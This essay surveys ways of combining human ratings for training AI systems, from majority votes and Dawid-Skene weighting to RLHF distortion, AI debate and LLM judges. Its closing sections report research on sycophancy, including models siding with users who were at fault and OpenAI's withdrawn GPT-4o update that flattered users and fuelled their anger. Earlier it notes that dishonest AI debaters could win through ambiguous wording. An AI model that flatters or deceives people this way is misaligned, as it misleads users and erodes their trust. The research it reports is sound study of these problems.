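In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had people label comments under German political parties' TikTok videos to separate hostility towards immigrants from criticism of immigration policy. Six people recruited through Prolific each answered two questions: whether the comment referred to immigrants or immigration, and whether it portrayed immigrants negatively. A comment counted as hostile if both answers were yes. In an earlier trial, ten other people were asked only whether each comment was anti-immigrant, and their agreement was very low (kappa 0.175).

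Either three or all six raters labelled each of 1,200 comments, and the researchers used the majority label. An expert then labelled 120 of these comments without seeing the raters' answers, and agreed with the majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% where the raters had been unanimous and 71.8% where they had split, so a split vote was a useful sign that the label was doubtful.

The expert's average kappa with individual raters was 0.65, compared with 0.47 between one rater and another. Condorcet's model predicts this pattern. If raters are each right 85% of the time and make independent mistakes, two of them will agree on 74.5% of comments, but someone who is always right will agree with each of them on 85%. The two kappas come from slightly different sets of comments, and the expert's contained more hostile ones. However, the raters were unanimous about two-thirds of the time in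 both sets, so the expert's wasn't obviously easier to judge.

Hakimi and colleagues say this pattern justifies combining the individual judgements into a majority label. It does if the raters were making mistakes about a shared definition, which is plausible here because everyone used the same guidelines. But a difference in values can produce the same pattern, and then the expert's agreement shows only that the expert shares the majority's values. For example, if 70% of raters belong to one camp and 30% to another, two random raters will agree 58% of the time on the questions that divide the camps, while an expert from the larger camp will agree with a random rater 70% of the time.

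The choice of raters may also have raised agreement. Hakimi and colleagues started with eight people and dropped two after a trial. They dropped one for failing the attention checks and the other, who had passed them, for agreeing too little with everyone else about negative portrayals (an average kappa of 0.13). The second rater may have misunderstood the question or had a different view of what is hostile. Of the six who remained, five were white and all lived in Germany. The researchers had not asked about their politics.

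### Majority votes and medians

Majority voting is the simplest way to combine labels, but it discards the size of the majority. A reply that six of 11 raters call harmful gets the same label as one that all 11 call harmful. Using the majority's label means treating the outvoted raters as mistaken if the question has a right answer, and favouring the majority's values over theirs if it doesn't.

With three or more labels, the most common one can be right even if most raters are wrong. If 40% of raters correctly call a reply "rude", while 30% call it "harmless" and 30% "dangerous", then "rude" will almost always be the most common label in a large enough group of independent raters.

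For scores on a scale, a developer can take the median, the middle score when all the scores are put in order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proof that the median becomes more reliable as a group grows, provided that raters are independent and not too biased. Specifically, the difference between their chances of scoring too high and too low must be smaller than their chance of being exactly right.

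This condition is hard to meet at the ends of a scale. Suppose a reply deserves 5 out of 5 for harm, and each rater has a 40% chance of giving it 5 and a 60% chance of giving less. Nobody can give it more than 5, so the mistakes can't cancel out. The median of a large group will be 4 or lower, and adding raters makes that wrong result more likely.

### Weighting raters by their accuracy

If a developer knows how accurate each rater is, she can give the better ones more weight. A rater who is right 90% of the time is nine times as likely to be right as wrong, and one who is right 60% of the time is 1.5 times as likely. When independent raters agree, these ratios multiply. Five of the weaker raters who agree have a combined ratio of 7.6, and six have 11.4, so it would take six to outweigh one stronger rater who disagrees.

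Developers usually don't know how accurate their raters are, because they don't know the right answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate both at once:

1. Start with a provisional label for each reply, such as the majority's.
2. For each rater, work out how often she says "harmful" when the provisional label is harmful, and how often when it is harmless.
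3. Use these rates to calculate the probability that each reply is harmful.
4. Recalculate the raters' rates from these probabilities, and repeat until the figures stop changing.

For example, suppose 20% of all replies are harmful. Anna flags 90% of the harmful ones, while Ben and Carl each flag only 40%. All three also flag 5% of harmless replies by mistake. Anna flags a new reply and the other two don't. The calculation multiplies the chances of seeing those three answers in each case:

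- if the reply is harmful: 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.065
- if the reply is harmless: 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.036

The probability that the reply is harmful is 0.065 / (0.065 + 0.036), or about 64%, even though two of the three raters passed it. This is because the method estimates that a pass from Ben or Carl is only weak evidence that a reply is harmless.

Dawid and Skene's method treats disagreement as error, so it can give people less weight because of their values. Suppose three raters out of ten consistently find a certain kind of joke cruel and the other seven don't. The method provisionally labels the jokes harmless, then estimates that the three are prone to false alarms. Their votes then count for less on other replies too, including some where the seven are divided. Majority voting would at least have counted all ten equally on every reply.

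The method also assumes that each rater is equally strict on every topic. One of Hakimi and colleagues' raters labelled 65% of comments about welfare and economic competition as hostile, about 40 percentage points more than the others did. The same rater hardly differed from them on comments cheering for the far-right party AfD, so a single error rate would have been wrong for both topics.

Sometimes the choice of method makes little difference. Hakimi and colleagues compared hate-speech classifiers trained on people's labels with ones trained on a language model's labels. The same classifiers scored higher whether they used the majority's labels or Dawid and Skene's probabilities as the standard.

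### Weighting raters by their confidence

A developer can also ask raters how sure they are and give confident answers more weight. Suppose two raters call a reply harmless and are 55% sure, while one calls it harmful and is 95% sure. If their mistakes are independent, their confidence is accurate, and harmful and harmless were equally likely to begin with, the reply is about 93% likely to be harmful. It would take 15 raters who were 55% sure to outweigh the one who was 95% sure.

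That makes the method easy to distort, because anyone who habitually says "95%" will dominate the result. Developers can check for this by including replies whose correct labels they know and counting how often each rater's 95% answers are right. There may be no such replies for questions of value. Raters do tend to repeat strong preferences more often than slight ones, but a rater can be consistently confident and still wrong.

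A rater asked "How sure are you?" may report how likely she is to be right, in which case weighting judgements by the answers corrects for error. But she may instead report how much the matter means to her, and then the weighting gives more influence to people who care more. That may be a reasonable way to settle a difference in values, but it rewards anyone who exaggerates.

### Views that a majority label erases

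A majority label can hide differences between groups. Young adults and LGBTQ+ people, for example, are more likely than others to find comments toxic. Suppose a group makes up 15% of the population and 80% of its members find a particular reply harmful, compared with 35% of everyone else. Overall, 42% of people find it harmful, so the majority label will usually be "harmless". If this happens with every such reply, the training data will contain almost no sign that the group objected.

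Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, report that even after allowing for careless labelling, more than a third of raters on average disagree when a comment is classified as toxic. They also cite a test that measured the chance that a classifier gives a random toxic comment a higher score than a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. The result was 0.95 against majority labels, which would suggest that the problem was nearly solved, but it fell to 0.73 when the test also counted the labels of people outside the majority.

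Training on each person's label separately instead of taking a vote doesn't necessarily help. A model that gives only one answer per comment makes the fewest errors by predicting what the largest group would say.

### Keeping the whole distribution

Some developers train a model to predict what share of people would choose each label, such as 40% calling a comment toxic and 60% not. This keeps disagreement in the data instead of treating it as error. The model can then distinguish a reply that nobody minds from one that bothers a large minority, and the developer can decide, for example, to block any reply that at least 30% of people would find harmful.

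The method needs many raters for each item. If 30% of people would object to a reply, there is a 34% chance that none of three raters will. A partial remedy is to assume some disagreement in advance, for instance by adding one imaginary vote to each side. A reply that none of three raters flagged would then have an estimated 20% chance of being flagged by the next rater, instead of 0%.

A distribution also mixes differences in values with other causes of disagreement, such as slips and misread questions. Gordon and colleagues object that it shows how many people disagree, but not who they are or why they disagree. The 30% who dislike a reply might be a random sample of the public, or they might be almost everyone who has lost a husband.

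In *Labels have Human Values*, Parappan and Henao (2026) try to keep some of that information by grouping ratings before training. They group them by the reasons raters gave, by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, or by raters' backgrounds. The model then learns to predict accurately for each group. A prediction that 50% of people will object to a set of replies could be right overall even if 80% of one group and 20% of another object. The training penalises that kind of error, and Parappan and Henao report more accurate predictions than earlier methods on several collections of ratings.

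Part of that success may come from an easier test. When Parappan and Henao group ratings by reasons, the model also uses the rater's stated reason to predict her label during testing. An explanation that a reply "ignores her duty to her father" nearly reveals the label. A chatbot that has just written a reply has no such explanation to use. Grouping by background avoids this problem, but Parappan and Henao accept that a person's background is only a rough substitute for her values.

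### Choosing whose votes count

Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which the developer decides openly whose judgements a system should follow. It works in four steps:

1. Raters label a collection of comments, and the developer records who gave each label, along with characteristics such as gender and ethnicity.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment, much as a film website predicts what each customer will enjoy.
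3. The developer chooses a jury, for example six men and six women, split evenly between four ethnic groups.
4. For each new comment, the program repeatedly picks raters who fit these seats, predicts their votes and combines the results.

The developer can also see who dissented and find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse a decision. The jury can vary by topic, with more seats for religious people when a comment is about religion. Gordon and colleagues model individuals rather than groups because members of a group often disagree.

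In one study, 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for judging toxic comments. Their juries contained 2.9 times as many non-white jurors as the original collection of ratings implied, and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors. Using these juries changed 14% of the classifications. A model that predicted individual jurors' scores was off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that made the same prediction for every juror.

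The 14% shows that the choice of jury matters, but not that the new classifications were better. No result could show that by itself, because jury learning treats disagreement as a difference in values and leaves the developer to decide whose values should prevail. A developer can have good reasons for a choice, and Gordon and colleagues suggest giving central roles to women and Black people because they are common targets of online harassment. But the method also lets a company choose a jury that tolerates whatever its customers like to post.

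The jurors are also a model's predictions rather than people. If the original collection contained only a few non-binary raters, giving non-binary jurors 31.5 times as many seats multiplies the influence of those few raters and of any mistakes the model makes about them. The method can't supply views that nobody collected, and jurors who share a false belief about medicine will vote for it.

### How RLHF can fail the average person

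Standard RLHF combines judgements even without a vote, because it fits one reward model to everyone's choices. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) showed that the result may suit people poorly on average.

They suppose that each person would get a benefit between 0 and 1 from each possible reply, and that everyone's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula using their own benefits, all multiplied by the same beta. At a beta of 5, someone who would get 1 from one reply and 0 from another picks the better one 99.3% of the time. Distortion compares the best achievable result with the actual one:

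distortion = highest possible average benefit / average benefit from the trained model

A distortion of 2 means that people get half the benefit they could have had. Some distortion is unavoidable because choices reveal too little about how much people care. Suppose many people tell a chatbot that they can't sleep. Reply A includes a crisis line number, which one in five of them badly needs. The rest would be slightly better off with any other reply.

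| | Benefit from reply A | Benefit from any other reply | Chance of picking A over another reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who need the number (20%) | 1 | 0 | 99.3% |
| Everyone else (80%) | 0 | 0.1 | 37.8% |
| Average | 0.20 | 0.08 | 50% |

Reply A does about 2.5 times as much good on average, yet every reply, including A, wins half its comparisons. The people who need the number can't express more than a near-certain choice for A, and the mild preferences of a large majority add up to offset theirs. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can identify the most valuable reply from the results.

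Gölz and colleagues proved that no method working from one comparison per person can guarantee a distortion below

(beta / 2) × (1 + e^(−beta)) / (1 − e^(−beta))

The limit is 1.08 when beta is 1, and 2.53 when beta is 5. Nash learning from human feedback achieves it. This method looks for a mixture of replies that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote, rather than giving replies scores. RLHF has a weaker guarantee, and can do far worse when developers require the trained model to stay close to the original one, as they usually do.

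Gölz and colleagues prove this with an example of three replies, which I adapt here to a beta of 5. For 97% of people, an excellent reply is worth 1, a decent one 0.2 and an odd one 0. The other 3% want only the odd reply, which is worth 1 to them. Nearly all the comparisons include the excellent reply. The odd reply beats it 3.6% of the time, because of the 3% who want it, and the decent reply beats it 3.2% of the time. RLHF therefore scores the odd reply above the decent one.

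This does no harm if the model can write the excellent reply. But if the original model almost never wrote it, and training has to keep the new model close to the original, only the other two replies are realistic options. RLHF then favours the odd reply, which has an average benefit of 0.03, over the decent one, which has 0.19. A tiny minority gets the reply it prefers at the expense of nearly everyone else, whereas people usually fear that majority voting will harm minorities.

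### Comparing replies the model would write

The problem in that example comes from asking raters about replies the model rarely writes. If the comparisons had come from the model's own output, most would have been between the decent reply and the odd one, and raters would have preferred the decent one in 71% of them.

Gölz and colleagues left open how badly RLHF could do in that case. Oko, Ulichney and colleagues answered this in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) for a version of RLHF that limits how extreme the reward scores can be. When the comparisons match what the original model writes, this version's distortion grows only in proportion to beta, which is the best any method can guarantee apart from a constant factor. When they don't match, distortion in a typical case also grows with the logarithm of the mismatch. If some reply is 150 times as common in the comparisons as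 in the model's output, that logarithm is about 5.

A developer can therefore avoid the worst losses by having raters compare replies from the model in training, rather than reusing comparisons of another system's replies. This doesn't help with the crisis line, because every comparison in that example came out even for reasons unrelated to which system wrote the replies. To find out that one person in five badly needs the number, the developer would have to learn how much the reply matters to each person. The developer could learn this by repeating comparisons with the same people, since those who care more choose more consistently, but this wouldn't work if people just repeated answers they remembered.

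All these results concern the average over everyone, which can be high while one group does badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives an example in which half of all users benefit only from one reply and half only from another. Any single policy yields an average benefit of 0.5, but a system that adjusts its replies to who is asking can give everyone the full benefit. The paper's method learns to adjust replies to users' groups, even when the groups overlap. In a test using people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-served group had a distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under Nash learning.

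Coffee is an easy case because it affects only the person who drinks it. A man who wants help hiding his gambling losses from his wife may rate a reply that helps him lie as the most beneficial, and his wife won't be among the raters in his group.

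## Giving raters time, discussion and AI help

Combining answers can cancel out mistakes that raters make independently, but it can't supply a fact that none of them knows. Having specialists such as surgeons and pharmacists read every reply would be expensive, so a developer may instead try to help ordinary raters judge better by giving them more time to think, letting them talk to one another, or providing an AI system that looks up facts and points out flaws.

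### Second thoughts and discussion

In 2015, 5,180 people at a public event in Buenos Aires answered eight general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower, with 20 seconds for each. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute to agree on each answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight again alone. *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates* (Navajas, Niella and colleagues, 2017) reports that a second attempt at the undiscussed questions reduced the error of the crowd's average by less than 3%. After discussion, individuals' errors fell by 31%. The average of four group answers had 49% less error than the average of 1,400 people's first answers.

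A second attempt did little for people who had learnt nothing new in between. A rater who doesn't know whether a widow can safely take her husband's sleeping tablets won't find out by spending longer on the reply. UK AISI treats the value of extra time for raters as an open question, partly because slower raters produce fewer ratings. It also cites research suggesting that people should decide quickly on very hard choices as well as very easy ones.

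Condorcet's theorem assumes that voters make independent mistakes, but discussion made the answers within each group more alike. It also made the groups differ more from each other, so their errors still tended to cancel out. Navajas and colleagues found that averaging revised answers from different groups gave 26% less error than averaging several from the same group. A developer who lets raters talk should therefore use many small groups and keep them separate.

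The groups did more than average their members' numbers. Their answers were more accurate than those from seven simple rules, including taking the median and following the most confident person. When the researchers repeated the experiment with 100 students, the students mostly reported sharing arguments and reasoning together.

Discussion changes value judgements too, but it is harder to tell whether it improves them. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025), annotators labelled sentences for prejudice against autistic people, first alone and later as a group. Half of them had individually given certain sentences a middle label, meaning prejudiced against disabled people but not against autistic people in particular. The group labelled the same sentences explicitly anti-autistic. The annotators also felt less confident about calling a sentence harmless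 in front of the others. They may have helped one another notice prejudice, or they may not have wanted to be seen excusing it. *The emergence of moral alignment within human groups* cites earlier findings that people tend to shift their moral views towards what they think the majority believes.

Deliberation doesn't guarantee agreement either. *A citizens' jury on euthanasia/assisted dying* reports that the views of the 15 members of a New Zealand jury became firmer and more polarised after they heard experts and deliberated.

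*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) describes a project on public space in which people gave ratings alone and again after small-group discussion. Discussion led some of them to reinterpret the criteria or notice different visual details. The project keeps both sets of ratings and records any remaining disagreement, because the two sets are evidence of different things. This approach seems right for chatbots too. A developer who wants to know what the public thinks now should collect ratings before any discussion, though the later ratings may be closer to people's considered views.

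### How critiques and debates could help

An AI critic reads an answer and points out possible faults. Suppose a family asks whether a surgeon was negligent, and the answer says the surgeon clearly was. The critic might point out that the family never said when the symptoms began. A rater might not have thought of this herself, but she can confirm it by rereading the question. Checking one specific claim is much easier than working out everything the answer should have covered.

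In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two equally capable models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides which is right. If one model claims that the hospital ignored a fever on the first day, the other can quote the line in the records that gives a normal temperature. The first must then dispute that line or drop the claim. Ideally the argument narrows until it depends on something the judge can check. Debate should also discourage false claims, because an expert opponent can expose them.

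UK AISI describes earlier trials with people in which dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or building arguments whose flaws were hard to find. For instance, a debater could use "negligent" in its everyday sense when describing the surgeon and in its legal sense when drawing a conclusion. Researchers have proposed letting debaters cross-examine each other to prevent this, but later experiments with people have not always included cross-examination.

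A moral disagreement may also never narrow to a fact the judge can look up. For example, if the models disagree about how much risk a surgeon may leave a patient with, the judge has to decide by her own values.

### Debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged factual claims about COVID-19 before and after AI help. Some read a debate, while others consulted a single AI adviser that argued for one answer. The table gives the share of correct judgements:

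| Judges' earlier beliefs | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% before, 71.1% after | 63.4% before, 55.9% after |
| Sceptical | 62.0% before, 69.0% after | 59.3% before, 64.3% after |

Debate had a statistically significant advantage over a single adviser for people with mainstream beliefs, but not for sceptics. Raters in ordinary RLHF are in much the same position as the people with a single adviser, because they read a persuasive answer without anyone arguing against it.

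Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested 507 people on ten scientific and technological subjects that few people know well. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, received AI help, and chose again. Some read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, while others had a single AI adviser. About half the participants started with a false general belief about the subject. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among people who read a debate, but went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those with a single adviser.

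The first of those results needs care, because guessing between two statements gives 50% accuracy. A debate that only confused everyone would have raised accuracy from 41.3% to about 50%. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, and in a group that small, 57.6% isn't reliably better than guessing. Another group, who read debates before discussing them, provide better evidence. Their final accuracy of 63.0% was clearly better than guessing, although the rise from 52.0% wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for running many tests.

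The judges then discussed the debate for three to ten minutes in groups of two to four, but this didn't improve their accuracy, which ended at 62.2%. They had presumably all read the same arguments, so they had less new information to share than the people in Buenos Aires. Confidence was more informative, as 74% of judges who rated theirs at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate were right.

Debate hasn't always helped on factual questions. Carro and colleagues summarise earlier experiments in which debate helped judges more than a single adviser did when the debaters could read a text the judges couldn't see. Without that advantage, judges who read a debate did not consistently do better than judges who answered directly.

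There is much less evidence on moral questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) had a language model judge debates on subjective questions, which the paper lists as a limitation because a judge's prior beliefs matter a great deal on such questions. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) had models debate 1,000 everyday dilemmas from an online forum and found that the debate format affected their verdicts.

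A debate could still help someone judge the reply about the care home by raising points she had missed, such as the father's wishes. But if she changes her mind, the developer can't tell whether she understands the case better or was just swayed by the more eloquent debater. Repeating the debate with the speaking order reversed, and with different models on each side, would show whether her verdict depends on the presentation.

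### Dividing items between people and AI

Bridgers and her co-authors propose that people and AI should each judge the items they are better at. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Human-AI Complementarity* by checking the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. They ran an AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, used its most common rating, and treated the share of valid runs that gave this rating as the AI's confidence. They also had people recruited through Prolific rate the same sentences, and used the majority's answer.

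| | AI's accuracy | People's accuracy (majority) |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,918 sentences | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| The 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less | 60.5% | 71.3% |

The AI was better overall, but people were better where it was unsure. Using people's answers for those 280 sentences and the AI's for the rest therefore improved the total:

gain = share of items given to people × (people's accuracy − AI's accuracy on those items) = (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) = 1.6 percentage points

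This raised accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it was among the best for these same sentences, so the gain on new sentences might be slightly smaller.

The method fails if the AI's confidence doesn't identify the right items to give to people, or if people find the same items hard. Both happened when Xu, Dahmani and colleagues tried it on a wider range of questions in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). GPT-5-mini alone was right 68.9% of the time, and dividing the items between it and people raised this only to 69.3%, a difference too small for the study to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and the model was about as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones. The participants were ordinary raters, so experts might have improved accuracy more.

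It isn't clear what the AI's confidence would mean for a value judgement. If a model approves the care-home reply in all 50 runs, that shows the model is consistent, not that the public approves. To find out how often such confidence matches public opinion, the developer would have to survey people anyway. If people are by definition the better judges of human preferences, as Jain and colleagues hold, the developer should divide the work by the kind of question. An AI system could look up the medical facts for a pharmacist to check, and people would judge whether the reply treats the widow decently, however confident the AI is.

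### Trusting the AI too much or too little

An AI assistant can help raters with the items they keep, provided they know when to believe it. Raters under-rely on the assistant when they get an item wrong that it got right, and over-rely on it when its mistakes make them do worse than they would have done alone.

Jain and colleagues measured both by showing different parts of the fact-checker's work to separate groups, with about 72 people in each. On the 280 sentences where the AI was unsure, the results included:

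- **Quotations from sources and search results:** When the AI's own hidden rating was right, raters' accuracy was 79.3%, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5%, a difference that could be chance.
- **The same material with the AI's reasoning and ratings:** Raters were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters when it was wrong. Overall they gained nothing significant.
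- **Two opposed cases from the AI, side by side:** These neither helped nor harmed raters, who may have ignored them.

Showing raters the evidence but not the verdict worked best. When the researchers took the majority answer from several such raters and used the AI's ratings for the other sentences, accuracy reached 91.3%.

Practice may explain some of the improvement from 89.3%, because the raters who saw the evidence took part later than the unaided ones. In a still later round, unaided raters from the same pool were right 82.7% of the time across all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. By then, the evidence no longer helped raters, and showing them the AI's full output with its confidence made them less accurate. A developer would need to keep testing whether an assistant still helps as raters improve.

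Xu and colleagues found a similar problem when they showed people the AI's two most likely answers with explanations. On questions where the AI was least confident, this raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's own 37.7%. But most of the gain came from people accepting correct suggestions, with accuracy rising by 17.4 points where the AI was right and by a non-significant 5.3 points where it was wrong. People also tended to favour the first suggestion even when the second was correct.

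Even sensible raters can rely too much on an AI assistant, because accepting its answer saves effort. Jain and colleagues cite research in which asking people to commit to an answer before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance.

These experiments could detect over-reliance because the researchers knew the right answers. If a rater reads an AI's verdict on the care-home reply and then agrees with it, the developer may be recording the AI's opinion as hers. It would be safer to show her relevant facts and anything the reply left out, let her judge, and reveal the AI's verdict only afterwards, if at all. This advice extends a fact-checking result to value judgements, so a developer should test it by comparing raters who see the verdict with raters who don't.

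### Replacing the rater with a language model

The cheapest option is to use a language model as the judge, as Kumar and colleagues did with some success for empathy. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) studied how to make a chatbot's advice reflect the values a person reports in a questionnaire. An LLM judge scored the logical quality of the advice from 1 to 5, and 52 people given the same instructions made 549 ratings of 299 pieces of advice. Agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.21 between the judge and a person but only 0.10 between two people.

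The judge therefore agreed with people about twice as well as they agreed with one another. This sounds like strong support for the judge, but both figures are close to zero. Suppose each person's rating combines something that all the raters respond to with variation of her own. If we treat the kappas roughly as correlations, the correlation between one person's ratings and the shared part is

√0.10 = 0.32

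and the correlation between the judge's scores and the shared part is

0.21 / 0.32 = 0.66

On these assumptions, the LLM judge is a better guide to the shared part than any one person is. But the shared part accounts for only 10% of the variation in people's ratings, and the calculation doesn't show that it is logical quality. If it were the length of the advice, a program that counted words would have a correlation of 0.32 with each person, which is about three times the correlation between two people and higher than the LLM judge's.

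Values may also have affected the judge's scores for logic. It was instructed to ignore which side the advice took, but it scored advice favouring personal goals, such as status or independence, lower than advice favouring concern for others (3.68 against 3.86 under one method). Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that the lower scores reflected the values rather than weaker arguments. People also gave much higher scores than the judge to the advice most strongly adapted to a person's values (3.88 on average against 3.41).

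In a second check, 51 people rated how strongly advice expressed particular values, such as caring or independence, and their 3,060 ratings correlated at 0.48 with the LLM's. This moderately supports using a model to describe which values a text expresses, but it doesn't show that the model can judge whether the advice gives those values the right weight.

Comparing a model with a majority can also make the model look better than it is. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), three people judged whether each of 108 messages was relevant to a discussion. A model agreed with their majority at a kappa of 0.74, while the three agreed with one another at 0.55. A majority varies less than one person's answers, so a fourth person's agreement with it might also have exceeded 0.55. The developer should compare the model with such a person before concluding that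 the model is the better rater.

People's preference for an AI's work is even weaker evidence. In *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI* (2026), 43.9% of participants preferred an AI annotator and 23.4% preferred a human one, although they had rated the two similarly on individual sentences. The paper suggests that the AI's annotations may have seemed more coherent or better formatted.

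Consistency doesn't make a model a good moral judge either. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it judged itself. The model rated the quality of arguments much as human annotators did, but they found that training could make its judgements more consistent without making them better.

Using several LLM judges helps only if they make different mistakes. When Carro and colleagues enlarged a panel of Claude Sonnet 4 copies from three to seven members, its accuracy on factual claims didn't rise significantly. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but it didn't make panels of copies more accurate. Different models may still share a bias about values, because their developers trained them on similar text and human ratings.

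A developer can test for such a bias by writing pairs of replies that reason equally well for opposite choices, such as caring for a father at home and moving him to a care home. People who favour each choice can check that the pairs are fair. If the judge consistently scores one side higher, it is biased towards that choice, even if its scores match the average rater's.

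## Value questions withheld from rater feedback

A rater with the right facts and plenty of time may still be the wrong person to ask. Someone who has just quarrelled with her sister is badly placed to score a reply about who was at fault. A crowdworker may judge replies about abortion carefully, but nobody has given her the right to decide what a chatbot tells millions of people about it. There are five main reasons for keeping a question out of rater feedback:

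- The rater is an interested party, who gains something from one of the answers, if only the pleasure of hearing that she was right.
- The public is so divided that the result depends on whom the developer happens to hire.
- Few people hold a stable view, so the ratings mostly reflect the wording or the order of the answers.
- The consequences are too distant or complicated for a rater to foresee.
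- The decision needs an authority that a hired rater lacks.

Using different raters would solve only some of these problems. A stranger with no stake in the sisters' quarrel could score the reply about it, but where the problem is that raters lack authority, replacing one crowdworker with another wouldn't help.

### Flattery and the interested rater

Sycophancy is the tendency of AI systems to flatter users or agree with them when they need correction. The preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two experiments on how sycophancy affects people seeking advice about personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, bringing the number of participants to 2,405.

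The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The forum had judged all the writers to be in the wrong, but on average the models backed the writer in 51% of cases. The Decoder describes one case in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were meant to take their rubbish home. OpenAI's GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable".

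In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute of this kind. They read a reply that either approved of what they had done or took the forum's side. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI system that the researchers had set up to approve or disapprove. The table gives the effect of approval, compared with disapproval, in points on a seven-point scale:

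| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute (801 people) | Own conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rating of the reply's quality | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |

People gave higher ratings to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. Many described the approving AI as "objective" or "fair". In one of the imagined-dispute experiments, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI system had. Participants trusted the supposed human more, but the reply swayed both groups about equally.

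The experiments compared approval with disapproval, so they can't show how far each moved people from where they began. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral reply because participants often took neutral replies as approval. In the third experiment, nobody had established who was at fault, so some of the people who felt more in the right may have been correct.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) did include a neutral AI, which gave several perspectives without taking sides. In a separate study of 1,099 people, participants blamed the other person in a conflict no more after one conversation with a sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. Blaming the other person is slightly different from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that some of the effect in the earlier experiments came from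 the disapproving replies.

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people talk to a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and one that challenged their views, then asked which they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices and, judging by the test statistic, the other two received about 25% and 20%. People who chose the sycophantic AI tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one more often said it gave the most objective advice. A developer might therefore get different answers by asking "Which gave you better advice?" instead of "Which do you prefer?" That might not be enough, though, because Cheng and colleagues' participants also rated flattering replies higher for quality.

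### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

The update added a new training reward based on whether users clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when the company tested it separately.

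Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests gave good results, and the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, so it trusted the users and released the model. It later called this the wrong decision and said it would in future hold back a model because of such doubts, even if users rated it well.

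The users' ratings were probably an accurate record of what they enjoyed, but OpenAI mistakenly treated them as evidence of what was good for the users.

### How much raters reward agreement

Most hired raters judge replies to other people's questions, so they have less reason than users to enjoy flattery. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, checked whether human ratings favour it anyway. They used a language model to score how far each reply validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved it, since agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophantic.

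They then compared how often the preferred reply was the more validating one with how often it was the less validating one. The table shows the difference in percentage points for three public datasets:

| Dataset | Who chose between replies | All claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, asked to choose as if they had written the request | +10.6 | +3.4 |
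| Community Alignment | People in five countries, recruited to represent diverse values | +1.5 | −2.3 |

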